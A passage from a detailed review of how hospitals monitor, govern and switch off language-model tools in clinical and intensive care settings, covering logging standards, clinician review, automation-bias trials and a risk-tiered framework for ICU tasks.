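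Users can also give fewer ratings over time. At the University of Louvain's hospital, a month-long pilot with 28 physicians produced 482 conversations (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025). The hospital then opened the assistant to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations. Feedback decreased compared with the pilot. The researchers suggest that people report less once a tool becomes routine. A hospital that only counted complaints could mistake such a decrease for an improvement. The researchers recommend automated monitoring alongside feedback.

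Louvain has one advantage over Stanford because it runs its model, Qwen3-235B, on its own servers. No outside company can replace the model without the hospital's knowledge, but the other causes of drift remain.

Feedback still helps find individual faults. One Hyperscribe user reported that the tool had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The developers traced the error to a vague instruction about who was speaking, rewrote the instruction and switched to speech software better at telling voices apart.

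To estimate an error rate, the hospital has to check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody rated. Intensive care needs its own sample because a hospital-wide one will mostly reflect other departments' work. At Stanford, the heaviest users are in diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases. Suppose 4% of Stanford's 719 summaries, or 29, came from intensive care. If the error rate in those 29 doubled, the hospital-wide average would rise only from 2.33 to 2.42 errors per summary, which would be easy to miss.

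### A standard log for medical AI

Hospitals that log different things can't easily compare their results. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a common format called MedLog, modelled on the syslog standard that computer systems use to record events. Each use of a model creates a record with nine fields. For Pike's summary on day nine, they might contain:

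| Field | Contents for Pike's summary |
|---|---|
| Header | The time of the request and a number linking related model calls |
| Model | The name and version of the model, and the databases it searched |
| User | The doctor, and the software that made the call |
| Target | Pike's patient number |
| Inputs | The doctor's question, the system prompt and the notes supplied |
| Internal artifacts | The passages that the search returned |
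| Outputs | The summary as the doctor saw it |
| Outcomes | Whether she was given penicillin, and what happened |
| Feedback | Any rating or comment |

The software writes the first fields when a request starts, so even a failed request leaves a record, and it can add outcomes days later. The internal artifacts are optional, but they matter most in a case like Pike's because they show whether the search returned the 2013 note. The model is at fault if the search returned the note and the summary omitted it, but a better model wouldn't help if the search never returned it.

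To save space, a log can hold pointers to the chart instead of copies. The pointers have to lead to the chart as it was when the model read it, or an investigator will see an allergy field that was corrected later and wonder how the model missed the allergy.

MedLog has had one substantial trial in intensive care, though with a prediction model rather than a language model. The University Hospital of Bern used it to log BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, during 212 admissions. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all alarms in the log did come in the first hour. Because a doctor is usually already at the bedside then, the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

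The log also showed a fault that was invisible at the bedside. BEACON's average risk score fell from 0.18 when a patient's last laboratory result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The scores partly reflected doctors' tendency to order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about. Earlier testing had found only a small effect because the researchers had excluded periods without recent results. A summary tool could mislead in a similar way by describing a patient as stable when nobody had measured anything new.

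At the University of California San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answers questions about sepsis care for quality reports. The software asked the model each question several times, and the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. The model was less consistent about whether a note meant the patient had already left the hospital, and gave conflicting answers to this question for 36.6% of the patients it was asked about. Notes also mention moves between wards and trips for procedures, which are common in intensive care. The log can show such disagreement automatically, but a person still has to find out which answer is right.

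Outcomes are the hardest field to fill in. In Bern, doctors measured lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues note that the alarm may not have caused the extra tests, since the doctors could have noticed the deterioration themselves. It would be just as hard to prove that a summary changed Pike's treatment. Stanford estimates the chat tool's benefit by assuming that each query saves ten minutes, which isn't a measurement of patient outcomes.

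With a shared format, hospitals could pool records after removing patients' identities, or each could analyse its own records and share only the totals, which is called federated monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests such a service, but only in simulation. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that data held separately by different organizations may limit monitoring across them. A single hospital can start using MedLog without anyone else's agreement, which makes it the more practical first step.

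### Who may switch the tool off

A log is of little use if nobody has to act on it. Keyes and colleagues built Stanford's framework around a duty to act when a tool doesn't work as it should, and they advise that each monitoring plan specify the measures, when to review them, who is responsible and what that person must do. However, the main text of Shah and colleagues' paper gives no error rate at which Stanford would stop ChatEHR and names no one with the power to stop it. Stanford may have settled both internally, but other hospitals can't adopt its rules without seeing them.

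Other proposals specify parts of such a rule. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing down the thresholds, escalation routes and withdrawal criteria before launch. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board, and three steps: pause, recalibrate, retire. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organizations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model.

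*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes an imaging platform with a two-stage rule for models that cross a limit. The hospital first tests the model again in silent mode, in which the model runs but clinicians don't see its output. If the problem remains, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* comes from trials of digital health programs, where the researchers sorted possible problems into green, yellow and red and wrote a fallback for when a problem occurred. An intensive care unit could adapt the idea like this:

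| Level | Example | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Answers take 50 seconds instead of 20 | IT staff, in working hours | Find the cause while the tool stays on |
| Yellow | One summary omits a documented drug reaction | The model's steward and the unit's clinical lead, the same day | Warn users, rerun the chart and retest on the reference set |
| Red | The medication data stop arriving, or one patient's data appear in another's summary | The senior doctor or nurse on duty, at once | Switch the tool off for the unit |

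A single omission is yellow here because omissions are common, and a rule that stopped the tool after each one would keep it off permanently. If the tool often misses severe drug reactions in the repeated runs, the problem becomes red. The statistical limits from the previous section can also serve as yellow triggers.

The person on duty needs the power to stop the model because faults also happen at night, when no committee is meeting. Restarting the model should be harder than stopping it, and should require a successful retest and approval from both the steward and the clinical lead. The switch should also stop only the model at fault. Stanford could presumably stop all its models by blocking the gateway, but that would also stop the seven automations, and people hesitate to use a switch that has side effects across the hospital.

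### What happens while it is off

A hospital can fall back on an earlier version of the model only until the vendor withdraws it, and Keyes mentioned that some of the models Stanford used had only a few months of support left. The hospital's contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of every model change and keep the old version available long enough for a retest. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also advises hospitals to divide monitoring duties with the vendor when they buy a tool.

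If no safe version exists, doctors have to read the chart themselves. If each query replaces ten minutes of searching, as Stanford assumes, then at about 300 queries a day this would add 50 hours of searching a day across the hospital. An intensive care unit should plan for its share, for example by keeping its old handover form in use and bringing in a second doctor for admissions with long histories. It should also practise preparing handovers without the tool, since a resident who joined after it arrived may never have done so.

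Switching the tool off doesn't remove the summaries that doctors have already read or pasted into charts. Staff can use the log to list every summary the faulty version wrote and contact the doctors who opened them, starting with cases where treatment is about to change, such as Pike's on day nine.

### How many hospitals can do this

The best figures on local checks in US hospitals cover predictive AI rather than language models. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. After launch, 79% monitored or evaluated at least some models, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. At another 18%, the respondent didn't know whether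 the hospital did.

These figures probably make monitoring look stronger than it is, because a hospital that checks a model once a year can give the same answer as one with a daily dashboard. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports from its interviews that most institutions or research groups used ad hoc methods. One informatics chief recalled settling on a yearly check because the hospital had been doing nothing before. Predictive models are also easier to monitor than language models that write summaries. A hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with whether the patient develops sepsis, but someone has to read a summary to find out whether it was right.

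Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made several bodies accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Sharing accountability can bring in more expertise, but it doesn't make clear whom a night nurse should call. Vanderbilt University ran into a related problem when it designed a monitoring dashboard. Its paper *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) highlights how hard it is to support teams spread across a health system as they respond to signs that a model is getting worse.

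Money is the other constraint. Larger hospitals and those in hospital groups were more likely to report local checks than small or independent ones. According to IHI, most health systems lack the staff and funding for comprehensive monitoring. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American whether AI would still be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. Hospitals do face some outside pressure to pay for monitoring. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI that includes monitoring as one of its five areas (HIT Consultant, 2026).

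A small hospital could start with a reduced version of MedLog that records only the header, the model and the output. Staff could use these records to find every summary a faulty version had written, but not to work out why Pike's allergy was missing. A larger partner could run the reference set and analyse the logs. The small hospital would still need one of its own staff on every shift who knows how to switch the tool off.

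## Whether clinicians catch the errors

Monitoring covers a sample of summaries, often days after doctors have used them. The clinician who opens a summary is usually the only person who reads it before it affects the patient. Nearly every hospital policy and part of the law on medical software therefore rely on that clinician's review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the reviewer can recognize them, and whether the reviewer can do anything effective about them. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

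### A review on the morning round

A doctor taking over Doreen Pike's care might have 12 patients to see and a summary that wrongly lists her allergies as "none known". To catch the mistake, the doctor has to notice that the claim needs checking, find the source, interpret it and correct the record.

The first step is probably the weakest, because nothing about "no known allergies" looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of speech-based documentation, points out that an omission may be even harder to notice, since a reader has to know what should be there. Interruptions make both kinds of error harder to notice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military showing that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot on their minds, as they easily can on an intensive care round when a ventilator alarm sounds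 or a family is waiting.

A doctor who checks will probably open the allergy field, but that field is wrong, and the 2013 note is in another hospital's file. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify.

If the doctor finds the note, they must decide which of two conflicting entries to believe without asking Pike, who is sedated. The summary then needs correcting, and so does the allergy field, or the next summary will repeat the mistake. Someone also has to tell the pharmacist who is preparing the penicillin.

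If a doctor completes each of the four steps 80% of the time, they fix only 41% of the errors (0.8⁴), because every step misses some of the errors that reach it. The 80% is hypothetical, and a doctor who is short of time will do worse at every step.

Review can still work well. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a reviewer can often tell from a dictated sentence what the speaker meant, whereas a doctor checking a summary of nine days has to go back to the chart. Doctors also differ in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used AI to write up consultations, 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation and 16% corrected a tenth of it or less.

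### The NYU Langone pilot

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, tested how well doctors edit summaries when they are short of time. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used a tool built into Epic's record system to write the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. The tool wrote one for each of 100 general medicine patients admitted for four to eight days in December 2023. They compared these texts with the ones the patients' own clinicians had written.

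Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the chart and three minutes to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (invented or incorrect statements). On average they changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text.

Eight attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) then compared the edited versions in pairs. Two of them judged each pair, giving 200 comparisons. They rated the model's versions as more complete and overall quality as about the same. On confabulations, they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, preferred the clinicians' version in 52 and preferred the model's in 19. In 43 of the 52, they rated the clinicians' version only slightly better.

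The residents edited the model's drafts less, and the edited versions contained somewhat more errors. Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that model drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. They list automation bias, the instruction, the way the tool processed the notes, and the study design as possible explanations. Since the residents didn't know who had written each text, although they may have guessed, any bias would probably have come more from the fluent writing than from trust in a machine.

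The attending physicians rated only the edited versions, so the study doesn't show how many errors the residents caught. The original drafts may have contained more errors. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could take in so little text that the tool had to summarize its own summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Newer models don't need that workaround. The researchers also concede that three minutes may have been too short, and they didn't assess how much harm the errors could do.

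The pilot is also a reason to be cautious about measuring the quality of drafts by how much clinicians edit them. A hospital whose doctors edit the drafts less over time could conclude that the drafts are improving, when the doctors may just be reading them less carefully.

### Duke's trial of Scout

Duke's trial of Scout, its record-search assistant, had a better result. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues recruited 20 physicians, nurses and other staff across seven specialties. Each filled in a template for ten patients, for example to prepare a discussion of a cancer case. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Scout for the first five patients and the record alone for the other five, or the reverse. Participants had to check Scout's work, and the researchers timed them until they were satisfied enough to submit each template. A senior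 physician who knew the patients scored each completed template without knowing whether the participant had used Scout.

With Scout, the average time per patient fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. Accuracy was 8.08 out of 10 without Scout and 8.28 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Completeness rose from 7.39 to 8.23. Participants also found the work less demanding.

The average accuracy score of 8.28 could still include a few dangerous mistakes. The scoring guide gives an incorrect allergy status as an example of an error that lowers the score to 6. Only one physician scored the results in each specialty, and none of the tasks came from intensive care. In the pilot, 213 people sent Scout 6,641 queries between September and December 2025, but only one of them, a nurse, worked in critical care.

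Gao and colleagues also ran a judge model on 70 of Scout's outputs. It flagged 27 claims as hallucinations and 24 as inaccuracies, and found nothing wrong in 47 outputs. The researchers then checked every claim in five outputs by hand. The judge had passed 170 of the 187 claims, all correctly, but 11 of the 17 it flagged were false alarms. In several of these, the judge had missed the correct evidence that Scout cited. Of the other six flagged claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation, and four were factual errors, or about 2% of the claims checked by hand.

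This gives the judge a specificity of 94% (170 of 181 supported claims). It flagged all six unsupported claims, but six is so few that its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The five outputs also contained a third of all the flags, so they may not be typical. Still, the check suggests that Scout made fewer errors than the judge reported. One kind of real error was repeating outdated information that a newer entry contradicted, which would be especially dangerous in intensive care.

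### Twenty seconds a claim

The Epic summaries described earlier had about 60 claims each. If a doctor needs 20 seconds to open and read the source for each claim, a full check takes about 20 minutes. Stanford assumes that a query to its own assistant saves ten minutes, so on that assumption checking every claim would take twice the time the tool saves.

| What the doctor checks | Claims per patient | Time per patient | Time for 12 patients |
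|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Drugs, allergies, organ support and limits on treatment | 15 | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Claims that bear on today's decisions | 5 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 20 minutes |

Twenty seconds is quick compared with the nearly two and a half minutes that clinicians took for each verdict when labeling statements for VeriFact. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports that a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one summary. Those were research exercises, and a doctor who already knows the patient can work much faster.

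The participants in the Scout trial can't have spent 20 seconds checking every claim. The five outputs the researchers examined had about 37 claims each, so checking one output at that rate would take more than 12 minutes, but the average task took six minutes from start to finish. Participants must have checked faster or checked only some claims. Their accuracy didn't suffer on average, so selective checking can work when people know which facts matter for the task.

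Starting with the claims behind the next decision makes more sense than checking claims at random. If two of the 60 claims are wrong and the doctor checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one error is only 31%. On the morning Pike's team is considering a penicillin, the doctor should look up her drug reactions and kidney function, even if the summary doesn't mention them.

Doctors may also misjudge how much time they save. In the Stanford pilot of discharge summaries, five of seven physicians cut their median documentation time by up to 2.9 minutes, but the reduction was not statistically significant, according to epocrates. Two-thirds of the physicians felt the tool saved them time. They also reported less burnout, which is a benefit even if they saved little time.

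### Trials with planted errors

Researchers measure automation bias directly by planting errors in a system's advice and seeing who follows it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got the original advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

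Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The right diagnosis was ranked first by 90.5% of physicians in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so these averages probably understate the effect of an error. If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, scores on the cases with errors must have dropped by about 28 points.

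Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

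AI advice can do harm in some cases and still help overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions before and after they saw a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

All of these experiments tested diagnosis or medical questions, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries. In a written case, the physician has the facts that contradict bad advice on the page. A summary's errors can be harder to catch because the contradicting fact is somewhere in the chart, which the summary is meant to save the doctor from reading. Errors are also much rarer in practice than in these experiments. After 40 accurate summaries, a doctor has little reason to suspect the next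 one, and *First, do NOHARM* (2025) notes that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. But doctors may be more careful with a real patient than with an invented one.

### Source links and warning lights

*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that NYU Langone linked every fact in the model's summaries to the original note after its pilot. Links make finding a source much faster, and Scout's links may be one reason its users could check their work within six minutes.

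A citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong in 48 decisions. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. This difference is very large, but some of it may come from harder questions, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random.

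Pike's allergy field could mislead her doctor in the same way. The summary reports no known allergies, and when the doctor clicks the link, as the policy requires, the field contains exactly those words. The doctor is then more confident in the summary. To prevent this, the link would also have to open the 2013 note.

Software can also highlight uncertain claims. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that a simple display can help, though the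 trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

A traffic light beside each claim in a summary would be only as reliable as the judge that sets it. If two-thirds of the warnings are false alarms, as in Duke's manual check, doctors will learn to ignore them. A green light beside a false statement could be worse than no light. Highlighting also doesn't reveal omissions unless the display reserves a line for each essential item and shows, for example, "Drug reactions: not mentioned."

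Explanations of a model's advice may not help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the influence of its biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.

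### Training, test errors and practice without the tool

The planted errors misled the Pakistani physicians despite their 20 hours of training. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Few intensive care units could spare 20 hours per doctor. A short session on the local tool's typical mistakes, such as wrong dates or outdated infusion rates, would probably be more useful than a general warning that AI can be wrong.

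An intensive care unit can find out what its doctors miss by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The unit could take frozen copies of charts and give doctors summaries of them with known errors and omissions, under the time pressure of a normal round. If the doctors caught 18 of 30, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would reveal a serious weakness. The unit could also see which doctors miss more often, wrong doses or omitted allergies. The planted errors should stay out of live charts, where someone might act on one before the test ends.

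Doctors may also get worse at reading charts if they stop doing it. In the Scout trial, half of the participants used the tool for five cases and then worked without it. The researchers found no sign of a carryover effect, but five cases are far too few for a skill to fade. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, although the evaluators did not. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who search for facts themselves become familiar with the chart, which gives them confidence. That familiarity also matters in intensive care because, if Pike's blood pressure collapses at 3 a.m., her doctor needs to know her history already.

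A unit can preserve it by having each trainee prepare one patient per shift from the chart alone, then compare the result with the model's summary. The same comparison lets the unit check the tool. Forming an opinion first doesn't fully protect trainees, because the physicians in the dermatology study did that and still abandoned 23 correct answers. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it for a first or a second opinion, so a unit that asks trainees to work alone first needn't lose that benefit.

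### Clinicians' own notes

Clinicians write faulty notes too. They copy old text forward, forget test results and mix up dates, and a nurse wrote Pike's wrong allergy entry. If a hospital holds a model to a standard its doctors don't meet, it may reject a tool that would make care safer. The fair comparison is between current practice and what clinicians produce with the tool after their usual review.

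The evidence on that comparison is mixed. The Scout results were at least as accurate as those from the record alone. At NYU Langone, the model's edited summaries were more complete but slightly less accurate. Comparisons of unedited text are also mixed. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch academic hospital, found similar scores for correctness, though physicians' summaries were more complete and the model's were more concise. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, the blinded study of 100 stays in San Francisco described earlier, reviewers rated the overall quality as similar but found more errors in the model's summaries.

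AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, mostly do worse than humans when their notes are compared. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which 11 products scored below human note-takers on every aspect of quality. In another, written by a vendor, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits.

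Measured error rates depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues audited 565 notes by three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%, often in information about allergies or medication. When they had one model review the same possible errors under two instructions, it counted 9.3% as real under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. A hospital therefore can't compare its model's error rate with a published figure for human notes. The same reviewers have to grade both kinds of notes by the same rules, without knowing which is which.

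The kind of error matters as well as the number. A tired resident may get one patient's history wrong, while a software fault can put the same mistake into every summary on the unit. A resident who writes even a poor note has read some of the chart and may remember a missing fact when the pharmacist calls, but a doctor can approve a good summary without opening the chart.

An intensive care unit could run its own comparison of 50 handovers that doctors write alone and 50 that they write with the model. The comparison should include patients with long stays, because the NYU Langone and San Francisco studies covered only stays of eight days or less, and Pike is on her ninth day.

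## Which intensive care tasks to allow

Even careful clinicians will miss some of a model's errors, so an intensive care unit also has to decide which tasks to give the model. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting tasks by how much harm a wrong output could do, whether the team could reverse a decision based on it, and how much clinical judgement a person needs to act on it safely.

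| Tier | Tasks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low risk) | Drafting discharge summaries, handover notes and records of family meetings; teaching material | A clinician reviews the text before use |
| 2 (moderate risk) | Summaries for ward rounds, guideline summaries, checklists | A clinician checks the output against the record or an authoritative source, and a senior clinician reviews anything that informs treatment |
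| 3 (high risk) | Drug doses, ventilator settings, blood pressure drugs, prognosis, triage, end-of-life decisions | Only governed research or controlled pilots |

Devanand and colleagues also warn of "tier creep". Suppose a doctor asks the model for a draft handover note on Doreen Pike, sees in it that her creatinine is rising, and asks whether to reduce her vancomycin. The conversation has gone from the lowest tier to the highest in two messages, but the screen looks the same. They therefore place anything that informs a treatment decision in Tier 2 or higher, however the conversation began.

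The framework rests on the consensus of its six authors, all based in Australia, and on a literature search that ended in January 2025, 17 months before publication. They describe it as hypothesis-generating and not ready for use as a practice guideline. It also has no legal force, since the law has its own tests for when software counts as a medical device.

A larger group has agreed on how to grade a model's output. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 panelists from 12 countries and regions voted on criteria such as accuracy and urgency, though 25 of them were from Taiwan. The criteria can help a unit judge a model's answer about Pike's antibiotics, but not whether anyone should have asked the model for it.

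### Diagnosis and treatment advice

Language models do well on intensive care exams. In one study covered by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly answered 93.3% of 1,181 questions from the European Diploma in Intensive Care and outscored the physicians.

Diagnosing patients from real records is harder. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models records covering the full hospital stays of 184 patients in Shenzhen, with the stated diagnoses removed. GPT-5.1 ranked the correct diagnosis first for 59.2% of patients, and Qiyuan 3.0.1, a model built for critical care, did so for 64.1%. The difference could be due to chance. The models had more information than a doctor has while treating a patient, because the records ran up to discharge.

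Results were even worse for treatment advice in a test of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) picked 930 half-hour windows from 94 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. At least two of five senior physicians read each patient's whole course and marked which actions would have helped and which to avoid in each window. For each window, the models received only the data available up to that moment and could recommend up to five actions.

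With the whole record in its context window, GPT-5.4 found 30.0% of the helpful actions, and 29.8% of its recommendations matched an action to avoid. When the researchers gave it a structured memory of trends and critical events, it found 53.4% of the helpful actions, but the share of its recommendations that matched an action to avoid rose to 47.3%. With the same kind of memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 53.4% of the helpful actions, up from 15.2%, and its share of harmful recommendations rose from 13.7% to 30.0%.

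The 47.3% rate of potentially harmful advice may be too high for an ordinary day, because most of the windows came from periods when doctors were intervening often. Software also matched recommendations to forbidden actions by how similar the phrases were. This worked well on 100 test pairs, but phrases as similar as "stop norepinephrine" and "reduce norepinephrine" can have very different effects. Even if half of the matches were wrong, nearly a quarter of the advice would be potentially harmful, which is far too much for routine use.

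The physicians also rated 5.2% of the treating doctors' actions as potentially harmful. They rated these actions using a different procedure, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result shows a weakness in studies that treat the doctors' decision as the right answer.

Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, compared a GPT-4-based tool and Gemini 2.5 Flash with physicians deciding whether patients could leave intensive care. The study collected cases as they arose, from September 2024 to May 2025. It scored the models against the physicians' decisions, so a model that correctly objected to a premature discharge would count as wrong.

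Prospective studies were rare in the earlier literature. Shi and colleagues count two among their 41 papers, although they mark three in their table. Those three covered the risk of needing a breathing tube, deaths from sepsis, and the reading of blood gas results. None tested whether patients did better when doctors used the model. Most of the 41 papers also had a high risk of bias, usually because of how the researchers analysed their data.

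A later prospective study, *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians*, compared a GPT-4-based ChatGPT with physicians on 50 acid–base cases. Each case described the patient at a single moment, without the trend or the response to treatment that a doctor would use at the bedside.

### Discharge summaries and handover notes

Devanand and colleagues put discharge summaries in Tier 1 because they expect errors there to be easy to detect and reverse. That is doubtful for omissions, because a reader can't see what is missing. Suppose Pike recovers and moves to a general ward with a summary that leaves out the 2013 reaction. The ward doctors, who have never met her, might discover the omission three weeks later, when someone gives her amoxicillin for a chest infection.

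The Irish study *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested whether models could write discharge summaries from intensive care records. Specialists listed the important events in six stays and checked whether the models' summaries included them. GPT-4 included 41.5% of the events, ChatGPT 19.2% and Llama 2 16.5%. The study covered only six stays and the models are old, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current product would perform.

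A larger study of general hospital patients had better results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, both reviewers trusted 85.3% of 292 summaries by a model and 95.5% of those by physicians. They rejected nine of the model's summaries, or 3.1%. At that rate, a unit that discharged 1,000 patients a year would have about 31 summaries that were unacceptable without correction.

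Notes drafted from conversation have the same weakness. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues had two models write notes from transcripts of five simulated rounds, and three physicians checked the notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69% of the clinical details right, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 80%. Omissions fell from 21.6% to 9.3%, though the newer model's notes were twice as long. The accuracy may be overstated because the physicians knew which model had written each note and the researchers had used one of the five cases to develop the instructions.

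The physicians rated nearly all of the errors as harmless or mildly harmful, but one of the additions is still worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the team would clarify a patient's code status, meaning whether to attempt resuscitation, although nobody on the round had discussed it. A night doctor reading this could assume that the day team was already handling it.

There is a good argument for leaving these tasks in Tier 1 anyway. Human notes are also incomplete. Verma and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' written notes for intensive care rounds lacked 22.9% of the data and their spoken presentations lacked 42.4%. Checking every draft in full may also take up the time a unit hoped to save.

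But the framework's own test is whether an error could directly harm the patient, and an error about Pike's allergy could. A practical compromise is to divide the document, keeping the account of her pneumonia in Tier 1 and putting drug reactions, current medication and limits on treatment in Tier 2, where someone checks them against the record.

### The round summary

A summary for the morning round contains no orders, but it can still affect care because the team tends to discuss what is on it. If it lists a patient's new fever under "pneumonia, day 9", the team may spend its few minutes discussing her lungs and not ask whether one of her intravenous lines is infected.

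Shen and colleagues found this kind of error, which they call anchoring bias, in the models they tested. The models kept an early interpretation of the patient after later evidence had contradicted it. They were also poor at judging whether a patient was improving, stable or deteriorating. GPT-5.4 was right at most 31.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.9%, while guessing among the three would give 33%. GPT-5.4's below-chance score suggests that it may have defined "stable" differently from the physicians, but its answers would still be misleading on a round.

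Herasevich, Strechen and Barwise of the Mayo Clinic report much better results with Gemini 2.5. They describe a tool for remote intensive care teams that summarizes more than 45 documents in under a minute when an alert signals that a patient is deteriorating. A panel of clinicians rated the summaries sufficiently complete in 99% of cases and found no critical hallucinations. The conference abstract doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 100, the true rate of critical hallucinations could still be about 3%.

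The two results can both be right, because the tasks differ. The Mayo tool mainly had to report what had happened and in what order, while Shen and colleagues asked for a judgement about whether the patient was improving or deteriorating. A round summary could therefore list Pike's creatinine values and leave the doctor to judge whether Pike is deteriorating.

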